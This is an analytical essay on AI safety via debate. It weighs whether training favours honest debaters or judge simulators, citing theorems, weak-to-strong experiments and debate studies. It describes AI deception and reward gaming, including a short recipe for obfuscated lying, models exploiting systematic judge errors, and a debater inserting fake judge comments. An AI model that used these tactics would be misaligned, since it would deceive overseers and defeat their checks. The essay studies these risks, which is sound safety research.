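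Debate makes honest reporting more complex as well. In the vault example, an honest reporter only has to answer questions about things people already understand, such as diamonds and rooms, but a debater also has to give reasons. "Unsafe" is easy to translate, but to defend that answer in the crosswind case, an honest debater has to put the steps of a long simulation into terms the judge can follow. The simulator can argue that every load is within its rating, using only ideas the judge already has.

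A debate that narrows to one disputed step requires less translation, because the honest debater has to explain only that step. However, the debater doesn't know in advance which step its opponent will dispute, so its policy must be able to translate any of them. Narrowing the dispute therefore saves time in each debate but may not shorten the policy much.

The honest debater also needs a rule for choosing which truths to tell, and open-ended questions may make that rule longer. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that choosing among the honest answers to a question such as how to design a chair seems to require something close to a model of the questioner's values. Christiano replied that an honest reporter could answer just the factual questions, while a debate settled which answer was best overall. The commenter objected that this only moves much of the problem to the judge, who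 could either judge honestly or predict how people would judge. If the judge is a trained model, it could learn either policy, just as the debater could.

Developers can influence how hard it is to translate beliefs and to model the judge through their choice of judge. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the debaters and the judge were models from the same Gemini 2.5 family, so they probably shared many concepts, which would make honest translation easy. But a debater that resembles its judge can also predict the judge easily, by considering how it would itself react to the same argument. A judge from an unrelated family would be harder to predict and perhaps also harder to explain things to. Training would be more likely to favour honesty if the judge understood the debater's concepts but the debater couldn't easily predict the judge's verdicts except by being right.

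## How judge errors reward the simulator

The honest reporter and the judge simulator score equally well unless the judge makes mistakes that the simulator can predict. In that case the simulator scores higher, and the debater learns honest reporting only if a bias towards honesty outweighs that advantage.

### What a wrong label costs

The calculation is simplest for a model that learns from labels. The judge writes down an answer to each yes-or-no question, and the model learns to predict it. In the formula that Marty and colleagues tested on image classifiers,

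total cost = bits for the policy + bits for the labels it fails to predict

A label costs −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, where p is the probability that the policy gave to that label. Suppose honest reporting is 5,000 bits shorter than simulating the judge, and the judge errs on 1% of cases. The honest reporter can't tell which cases these are, so it does best by giving its own answer a probability of 99%. It then pays about 0.0145 bits when the judge is right and 6.64 bits when the judge is wrong, which averages out to

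0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081 bits per case

A simulator that predicts every label exactly incurs no penalty, so the honest reporter's 5,000-bit lead runs out after 5,000 / 0.081, or about 62,000, cases. The roughly 620 wrong labels among them are enough to cancel prior odds of 2<sup>5000</sup> to 1.

If the judge's errors are random, the simulator can't predict them any better than the honest reporter can. Both need 0.081 bits per case to encode the errors, so the simulator never catches up. Other cases fall in between, such as a judge who errs on some long questions but no others.

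| Where the judge's errors fall (1% of all cases) | Honest reporter pays per case | Simulator pays per case | Simulator overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly where the simulator predicts | 0.081 bits | Nothing | 62,000 cases |
| On a tenth of the long questions, which are a tenth of all questions | 0.081 bits | 0.047 bits | 148,000 cases |
| At random | 0.081 bits | 0.081 bits | Never |

A wrong label penalizes honest reporting only if the model knows the correct answer. Christiano gives the example of a person who counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from view. If the model hasn't noticed the hidden chair either, its honest answer matches the label and isn't penalized.

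Training may also find a compromise between honesty and simulation. A model could report its beliefs except where the judge is known to err. For example, if the judge accepts every proof longer than ten pages, the model could call all such proofs correct. If that exception takes 300 bits and covers all the judge's errors, this policy overtakes pure honesty after about 3,700 cases. It is also 4,700 bits shorter than the simulator, and more cases don't close that gap because both policies predict every label.

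This would be better than full simulation, because the patched policy is still honest about everything outside its exception. But each new kind of error needs another exception. At 300 bits each, 17 exceptions would take 5,100 bits, more than the simulator's extra 5,000. The simulator therefore has the greatest advantage when the judge's errors are predictable but varied.

### When training uses rewards

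A debater learns from rewards, which have no natural conversion into bits. Suppose training gives one extra win the same weight as b bits of description length, and adds up this advantage over the whole run. If the simulator wins an extra 1% of debates, it overtakes the honest reporter after N debates, where

0.01 × b × N = 5,000

That is 500,000 debates if b is 1, and 50,000 if b is 10. Nobody knows the value of b for a real training run, and it probably depends on settings such as how strongly developers penalise a model for moving away from its starting point.

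Some of the judge's errors are learnable but harmless when a policy is trained on rewards. On the long questions in the table, the judge gives the right answer 90% of the time, so the right answer still has the highest expected reward. The simulator would give it too, and would earn no more than the honest reporter. Modelling the judge's weakness improved the simulator's label predictions only by making them less confident. When a policy has to commit to one answer, the simulator gains only if the judge is more likely to accept a falsehood than the truth. Similarly, image classifiers can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

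Labels also reveal the judge's mistakes directly, whereas a debater has to try a falsehood to discover that it wins. An honest reporter that never tries a falsehood will stay honest even if a simulator would earn more reward. This offers limited protection, because reinforcement learning relies on models varying their answers.

On the other hand, a debater chooses what the judge sees, so an error rate measured on ordinary answers may be misleading. Suppose a debater can't solve a problem but can write 100 different wrong solutions, and each has an independent 1% chance of being accepted by the judge. The judge would accept at least one of them on 63% of such problems. An honest reporter would have to admit that it had no solution, while a good simulator would find the one the judge would accept. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that optimisation pressure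 on AI systems that do safety research concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The judge used in training may also differ from the judge that developers care about. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish a reward for being correct, a reward based on ratings from people with limited time, and the automatic reward used in training, which imitates those ratings. A debater trained against an AI stand-in for human judges can gain reward from mistakes that no person would make. Those mistakes are easier to catch afterwards, since people can still recognise the bad answers, but people will miss the mistakes that they share with the stand-in.

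### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues represent training as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables affect which others. Some variables describe the world, and the others are the model's decisions and rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the model receives the variable's value before making that decision.

In one of their examples, a model reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody has recorded it. It is "latent", meaning that the developers can't observe it directly. The rewards the developers give can't depend directly on sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

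The model also has its own version of the diagram, which represents its beliefs. An honest answer is the most probable one according to that version. If the model is capable enough and sees enough to determine the truth, its honest answers are the true ones. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always recognise them.

To represent developers who can't, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, which makes its best guess from what it can see and rewards the model for giving the same answer. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake on a question if, given what the model sees, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable true answer. This is a stricter condition than being able to predict some of the judge's errors. The judge who gets a tenth of long questions wrong makes no learnable mistakes, because their most probable answer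 is still the true one.

According to Theorem 5.1 in their paper, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is a judge simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the model always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, even when conditions change. To do this, it must have learned an accurate model of its environment, including the evaluator. When the evaluator makes a learnable mistake on a question, the model can therefore predict both the likely truth and the evaluator's likely answer. Only the evaluator's answer earns the reward, so the model gives that answer without believing it.

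As mentioned earlier, Theorem 5.2 shows that a training strategy indifferent between equally capable models may produce the simulator even if the evaluator is always right during training. Honesty is therefore not guaranteed, but the theorem doesn't give the probability of getting the simulator, so it does not show that dishonesty is likely.

An inductive bias towards honesty would violate the indifference assumption in Theorem 5.2. However, it can't help under Theorem 5.1, where the honest reporter earns less than the maximum reward and so isn't among the robustly capable models, however short its description is.

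But no real debater is robustly capable in this demanding sense. In the example with labels, the simulator needed 62,000 cases to overtake. Theorem 5.1 describes where training ends up once a model has fully exploited the reward, but not how long that takes. A bias towards honesty may still decide the outcome of a run that stops earlier, particularly if the judge makes few learnable errors.

The formal version of Theorem 5.1 also requires the best answers only under training conditions. The patched honest reporter, which makes an exception for each of the judge's known errors, could meet that requirement and still be honest about other things. The theorem therefore establishes dishonesty on questions the judge predictably gets wrong, but not how far that dishonesty extends to other questions.

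Both theorems assume a shared set of variables, with every question referring unambiguously to one of them. They also assume that the evaluator has an accurate picture of how the world works and errs only because it sees too little, which Friedl and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. Theorem 5.1 is further limited to "almost all" environments with a single decision and a single reward, in which the best policy depends on the state of the world. It also requires that the model's answer affect nothing else that influences the reward.

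Debate violates that last condition, since a debater's statement changes what the opponent says and what the judge believes. The evaluator in the theorem forms an opinion from its own evidence and then checks whether the model's answer matches. A debater can try to change the judge's opinion, which gives it more ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but its opponent can try to undo the effect. Theorem 5.1 therefore suggests a risk for debate but doesn't directly prove anything about it.

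### Do models copy their supervisors' mistakes?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They compared a weak supervisor with a stronger student trained on correct labels, then measured how much of that performance gap the student closed when trained on the supervisor's labels instead. In an image test, for example, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. The student was right 74.9% of the time with correct labels and 64.2% with the supervisor's labels, so it closed 41.5% of the gap. A student that simulated its supervisor perfectly would close none of it.

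The students copied some, but not all, of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. This fits the total-cost account, in which more data eventually makes it worthwhile to learn the supervisor's errors.

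Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But the small supervisors in these experiments made mistakes that the students had never specifically learned to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting people, so imitation may be more of a problem with those models.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested this concern by making the supervisor easy to simulate. In one experiment, the supervisor used only a subset of the features available to the student, and the student barely outperformed it. When the supervisor's errors were replaced with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. A more extreme test added the supervisor's answer to every question. Students then closed 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.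 A debater with a good model of its judge is in a similar position, although it has to predict the judge's answer instead of reading it.

Rewarding students for being confident in their own answers, even when the labels disagreed, partly helped. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. This reward works like a bias towards the student's own beliefs. But when the question contained the supervisor's answer, students closed only about 5% of the gap on average, so the bias was usually too weak to overcome such an easy way to predict the labels.

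*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for a simple class of linear learners, students inherit the part of a supervisor's error that they can represent and filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 6 when it can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error and 3 when it can't. Large language models are not linear learners, but the result suggests that a debater that can represent how people think, and therefore many of their mistakes, may filter out few of those mistakes.

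Experiments with language models also suggest that accuracy alone is a poor measure of a supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 12 pairs of weak supervisors and stronger students on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that a student's gains depend on how well its knowledge complements the supervisor's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a student trained for too long will overfit to the weak supervision.

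It is hard to know when to stop training without correct answers. In Burns and colleagues' experiments on language tasks, stopping each run at its most accurate point closed about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that point required the true labels. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical unlabelled data, where learning from a given supervisor helps in one and hurts in the other. Telling them apart requires at least some correct answers, and developers may have none for the questions that most need debate.

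Wen and colleagues looked for similar effects with human raters. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories, using automatic rewards meant to approximate human judgment, and asked people to check the answers within three minutes. Training barely improved accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points. In a programming test, that share rose by 18.3 points.

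In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the story experiment. The reward model never received the stories, and the models received extracts so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. They repeated the training in one of the two story settings with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They did not repeat the human ratings.

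The original experiment is weak evidence that models learn to hide what they know, because most of the time the model couldn't know the answer and could earn more reward only by learning to sound convincing. The corrected version is more favorable to honesty, but it resembles the overloaded cable example, where the judge can check the truth, so it doesn't test a model that knows the answer when the judge can't find it.

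The programming experiment shows a learnable error more clearly. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, about 2.4 each on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, people approved of its programs more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. "Judges only try simple inputs" is a short rule, and a model can exploit it without simulating everything else about the judge. This experiment was also flawed, because the model saw only part of the description for about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun it.

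Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that exploits known biases in reward models and conceals that it does so (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They built in this behaviour to test methods of detecting it. The model shows that a language model can learn and use a supervisor's systematic errors, but not how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

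### Patterns in the errors of debate judges

In these studies, supervisors label or rate answers without hearing a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also make patterned errors when they judge debates. They used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique aimed at a known bias: an early framing of the case, a logical fallacy, unnecessary jargon or extra length.

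Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The study is therefore better evidence that judges respond to rhetoric in general than that they have any one of these biases.

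The way Liu and colleagues selected the debates probably makes the effect larger than typical rhetoric would produce. They showed each manipulated debate to six language models, kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away, and rewrote the debates that failed. Training on an AI judge's verdicts would select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way, so the selected debates may still resemble what a trained debater would produce. But these debaters followed instructions to use the techniques, and the study doesn't show that debaters would discover them through training.

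An advantage of 8.6 points is much larger than the 1% in the earlier example, but it isn't specific to dishonest debaters. Liu and colleagues gave the techniques to both true and false accusers, and an honest debater can also use jargon or speak at length. Such biases reward debaters who attend to the judge, which both policies may do. They favour the simulator more clearly when an honest debater would avoid the technique, such as a deliberate fallacy.

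The largest effect in the study seems to concern speaking order. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second, which means most of them chose the wrong one of two suspects. If this reflects a preference for the first speaker, it is a learnable mistake even in Friedl and colleagues' strict sense, and a simulator could predict it from the order of speeches alone. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and the pair in which the side accusing the culprit spoke second may have been harder.

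Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using a technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warning judges about rhetoric may therefore help, although people who spot it may be better judges for other reasons.

### Training only on verdicts the judge is sure of

Christiano's proposed remedy requires only that the labels contain no errors that the model can recognise as errors. Developers would ask the model for pairs of answers and train only on comparisons where the judge is confident that one answer is better. Training then penalises an honest answer only if the judge confidently prefers a worse one.

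Suppose the judge is sure about half of the cases and wrong about only 0.1% of those. The honest reporter then loses about 0.0114 bits of its 5,000-bit lead with each case that developers keep, so the lead lasts for about 440,000 kept cases. Since they keep only half of the cases, developers would have to collect about 880,000 before the simulator overtook, compared with 62,000 before. The lead still runs out eventually if the judge makes any confident mistakes that the simulator can predict.

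Collecting more votes from the same judge doesn't solve this. If each of eight votes has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all eight will be wrong only once in 100 million cases. If the judge always falls for the same fallacy, all eight will be wrong every time it appears, and their agreement will look like confidence. Hilton and Irving make a similar distinction between noise and systematic error in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A debate protocol can overcome noise by sampling enough human answers, but systematic error requires a protocol that stays safe when some human answers are consistently wrong.

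Even a small share of systematic errors can matter in debate. Suppose people would answer only one in a thousand possible questions wrongly. A debater who knows which questions those are may be able to steer the argument towards them, so the judge could face them far more often than one time in a thousand.

Filtering by confidence also depends on people feeling unsure about the judgments they get wrong. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, people became more likely to approve wrong answers with high confidence after the model was trained, though flaws in the story experiment make the size of this effect doubtful. Filtering could even encourage the problem, because rewarding an answer only when the judge feels sure gives a debater a reason to increase the judge's confidence.

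Christiano suggests asking the model itself to explain how the judge might have gone wrong. The explanation would only need to be plausible enough for the judge to withdraw a confident verdict. In the chair example, the model could point out that one chair might be hidden from view. But a dishonest model could invent such explanations to avoid being marked down, and Christiano admits that training wouldn't penalise them if they were plausible. He hopes that an inductive bias towards honesty would prevent the model from learning to invent them, so the remedy relies partly on the bias it is meant to protect.

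Dropping the uncertain cases has another drawback. A careful judge would be unsure about the crosswind example, so that comparison would never enter the training data. The data would consist mostly of questions like the overloaded cable, on which the honest reporter and the simulator give the same answer. If the filtering worked perfectly, the judge would make no mistakes in training, as in Theorem 5.2, and the outcome would again depend on which policy training prefers.

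## How an opponent changes the comparison

The reporter in the SmartVault example has no opponent. Its judge sees a video and an answer, and nobody points out what the answer omits. In debate, an equally capable model gains whenever the first debater loses, so it has an incentive to point out such omissions. An opponent can therefore keep some falsehoods from being rewarded, but only those it can expose to the judge.

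### Predicting the verdict after a rebuttal

A simulator that answers alone picks the answer s that the judge is most likely to accept. In a debate, it also has to allow for the reply r that would damage its case most:

alone: choose s to maximise P(judge accepts s)

in debate: choose s to maximise min<sub>r</sub> P(judge accepts s after hearing r)

The table applies both rules to the two bridges, with invented probabilities for a judge who rarely checks the table of loads unless someone points to it.

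| What the debater could say | Accepted with no reply | Accepted after the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded cable: "Safe, the rating includes a generous margin" | 70% | 5% |
| Overloaded cable: "Unsafe, a cable carries more than its rating" | 60% | 55% |
| Crosswind: "Safe, every load is within its rating" | 85% | 75% |
| Crosswind: "Unsafe, a steady wind will shake the deck apart" | 40% | 25% |

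Without an opponent, the simulator would call both bridges safe. With one, it would report the overloaded cable but still call the other bridge safe, because the opponent can't get the judge to follow the crosswind simulation.

An opponent who exposes some falsehoods reduces the reward for simulating the judge. In the earlier illustration, a simulator that won an extra 1% of debates needed 500,000 debates to overcome a 5,000-bit disadvantage, if each extra win counted for one bit. If the opponent eliminates nine-tenths of those extra wins, the simulator needs 5 million debates. Any initial advantage honesty has would therefore last ten times as long, but the simulator would still eventually overcome it.

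Adding an opponent lengthens the simulator's description much less. Its rule becomes "choose the statement that does best after the strongest reply", which is only a few words longer than the rule for answering alone. Planning for replies mainly requires more computation, which the simplicity prior doesn't penalize.

An opponent can also make the judge less accurate by raising a convincing but false objection to a true answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. Debate did better when the judge was above a certain capability level. Below that level, a judge presumably can't tell a good rebuttal from a bad one, so the opponent adds little.

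### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their claim relies on the liar's story having to survive every objection the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one that the judge accepts.

They illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some large number. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the numbers up to a million. Bob asks her to split it into totals for the lower and upper halves. At least one of these must be false, so Bob picks a false one and asks her to split it again. After about 20 rounds, Alice is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. If Alice's first answer is true, Bob has no way to win. The method depends on Bob knowing at every step which half contains an error.

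A liar may also have to explain facts that don't fit the lie. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob says that the animal is a dog and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

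In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge was right more often when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Accuracy was then 88.9% with six revealed pixels and 85.2% with four, but it fell to 74.4% and 59.7% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. The opponent was equally strong in both versions, but it was much harder to beat when it could change its lie during the debate.

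Barnes and Christiano designed a rule called cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what their statements mean. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Because the copy has no access to the rest of the debate, it can't tailor its answer to later arguments. A liar must either settle the details in advance, which gives the opponent specific claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

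Refuting lies also requires an opponent of similar strength. Arnesen and colleagues expect better debaters to produce more accurate verdicts as long as their ability to refute arguments improves as fast as their ability to make them. Self-play helps because both sides use the same model. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover. The opponent would still have to convince the judge, who can't read the activations.

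The claim about lying concerns optimal play, which real debaters only approximate. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the optimum would be honest but sometimes miss arguments, though they admit this is "far from a solid argument". One reason for doubt is that a losing debater has an incentive to gamble. In Go, a player who is behind may start a risky fight because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. A debater who expects to lose may try a lie for the same reason. Irving and colleagues suggest having the judge award a score between −1 and 1, so that debaters have no incentive to take gambles that lower their expected score.

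Rewarding wins can also penalize a debater for being honest about uncertainty. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They would instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.03 bits if the claim is true and loses about 7.6 bits if it is false, for an average loss of

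0.02 × 7.64 − 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.12 bits

Under the first rule, training rewards overconfidence, even if honest reporting is the shortest policy and the judge makes no mistakes.

### How honest debaters could forget to refute lies

Even if honesty is the best strategy, self-play may not settle on it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to point out flaws as they become honest. Once nobody lies, they get no practice at refuting lies and forget how. One then starts lying again and wins until the other relearns how to respond.

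A preference for short policies could make this worse. When nobody lies, removing the part of a policy that refutes lies shortens the policy without reducing its reward. If lies appear in one debate in a thousand, that part affects only a thousandth of the rewards, and training may still do little to preserve it. The simplest policy learned against honest opponents may therefore be easy for a liar to beat.

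Developers can train a debater against a pool of opponents from different stages of training, so that it keeps facing lies from earlier stages. Irving and colleagues note that this doesn't always work and isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, used such a pool, but later versions did well without one.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles in their debate training by pairing versions of Alice and Bob from points 5% of the training run apart. They saw no clear cycling, and Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%. This is encouraging, but comparing nearby versions could miss a skill that fades slowly. Their game also rewarded Bob for attacking every solution, so he never had a long honest period in which that skill could fade.

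### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Counting primes by repeated halving fails if the honest debater can't tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors and supports this with two statements, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false but doesn't know which. If it always knew which to challenge, it could find the factors.

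Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the judge might learn that factoring is hard and become suspicious. But they give a general recipe, in which the debater starts with an answer it has to defend and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies the answer. It then defends those statements in the same way until the argument is large.

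The recipe can be written exactly in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater defends F with two claims:

1. A

2. A implies F

The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Splitting each claim in a similar way gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checked ten at random would find the false claim in about 1% of debates.

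The dishonest side therefore doesn't need to know where the flaw in its argument is. Its ignorance helps, because an equally capable opponent won't know either. It also doesn't need to know whether its answer is true, since the method works either way. That makes obfuscation well suited to a judge simulator, which can choose the answer the judge will like and build an argument for it without consulting its own belief about the question.

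The liar's recipe takes only about 60 words, which weakens the argument that a careful judge and a capable opponent would force a deliberate liar to have a long description. If a language model gives each word a probability of 1/64, the recipe takes 360 bits to encode. The liar must also produce plausible subclaims, but an honest debater needs the same skill to break down its own arguments. The extra instructions for lying could therefore be short and still be enough to beat a capable opponent.

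The judge can't simply reject every long argument, because honest ones can look the same as obfuscated ones. In the physics debates of Barnes and Christiano, two honest arguments had reached about 30 steps with less than half of each written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. A dishonest critic could claim that such an argument had an error somewhere, just as an honest critic would say of an obfuscated one. Trusting long arguments therefore lets obfuscated falsehoods win, while distrusting them makes true answers lose if they need long arguments.

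The honest debater could argue that the other side's reasoning is suspicious as a whole. It may be right, but it may be relying on a feel for physics that it gained from many earlier problems and can't explain step by step. Barnes and Christiano found that cross-examination and their other rules did not solve this problem. They concluded that debate can be trusted mainly when an argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter.

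Their evidence comes from people who deliberately searched for dishonest strategies, so it doesn't show how often trained models would discover this one.

### Rewarding the critic for being uncertain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, prover-estimator debate, changes the critic's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In each round, the system compares Bob's probability for a claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction correctly and loses if she didn't. In the final round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

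Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and her reward is small. If she does the same in the next round, his error is at most about one percentage point. She can't win much by hiding a flaw from both of them, because she has to show Bob is wrong in a particular direction.

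The protocol makes debating harder for an honest Alice too, because Bob can express a little doubt about everything. Suppose a proof needs all 100 of its steps, and Bob gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong. Each estimate is nearly right, but if no two of the errors can occur together, the estimates add up to a 100% chance that the proof fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that Alice can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε changes the chance of the conclusion by at most ρε. The 100-step proof has a ρ of 100. In their contrasting example, the question is whether a majority of the studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4.

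Stability also affects how many debates training needs. The number required for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10, before multiplying by a constant.

To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument and must be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly. Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a false argument. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects that answer. This is safer than accepting a false answer, but it may rule out answers that depend on long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for less precise ones.

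An earlier version of their paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. The corrected theorem shows that, under the protocol's assumptions, Alice answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can.

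The theorem doesn't establish whether honesty has a short description or whether training will reach the equilibrium. It shows that a suitable Bob exists who needs only moderately more computation than Alice. But the proof constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the true answers, which nobody has during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure can't be run, so developers have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob.

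Bob doesn't have to be an honest reporter either. His probabilities only have to be close enough to the truth that Alice can't exploit the difference, so "say whatever Alice can't exploit" could serve him as well as "report what you believe". The theorem supports Alice's honesty about the original question if the human judgments at the end are sound. A simulator could still exploit systematic human errors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to future protocols.

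In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks had checkable answers and required reasoning over long texts. The results were discouraging, even though Guan and Hou had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### What the safety case needs from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows where a claim about training would fit in an argument for safety. That argument rests on four claims: that the AI agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the agent won't become much less honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors.

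The first two claims do not require honesty to be the simplest policy. If good debaters are mostly honest, developers only need to train a good debater. The exploration guarantees are meant to ensure that training produces one, because a debater can't learn a winning honest strategy that is never tried during training. A bias towards honesty would make such strategies easier to find, but the case could succeed without one.

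Better exploration makes the outcome worse if the second claim is false. When the judge makes predictable mistakes, a training process that explores more is more likely to find strategies that exploit those mistakes. Exploration guarantees therefore complement a good debate protocol but can't replace it. The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques".

### What Alice and Bob learned

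The clearest evidence of how an opponent affects training comes from 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems in three ways. In the first, Alice wrote a solution and the judge ruled on it. In the second, Bob criticised her solution before the judge ruled. In the third, an automatic checker compared Alice's final answer with the correct one, which showed roughly how well the model could do with perfect supervision.

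| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and third methods:

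(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only about two percentage points, based on three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the lack of a later decline more important, since developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

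Without Bob, Alice learned to tailor her solutions to the judge. She used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. She also inserted fake comments attributed to the judge or to Bob. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these comments, and by the 60% mark almost all did. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

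One of these solutions concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The problem asks in how many orders the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 is already typed. Alice answered 128 because she assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. She overlooked that the secretary might have typed it before lunch, or that it might arrive after some of the others had been typed. Her solution then described an imaginary Bob finding no flaws and an imaginary judge calling the logic clean. The real judge repeated her reasoning and ruled in her favour.

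This resembles a judge simulator, although Alice may have learned a collection of tricks instead of a full model of the judge. It is also unclear whether she was dishonest in the sense of saying things she didn't believe. She may have stopped working out the right answer because she no longer needed it. Either way, whatever initial bias the model had towards reporting correct solutions did not last when the judge could be fooled.

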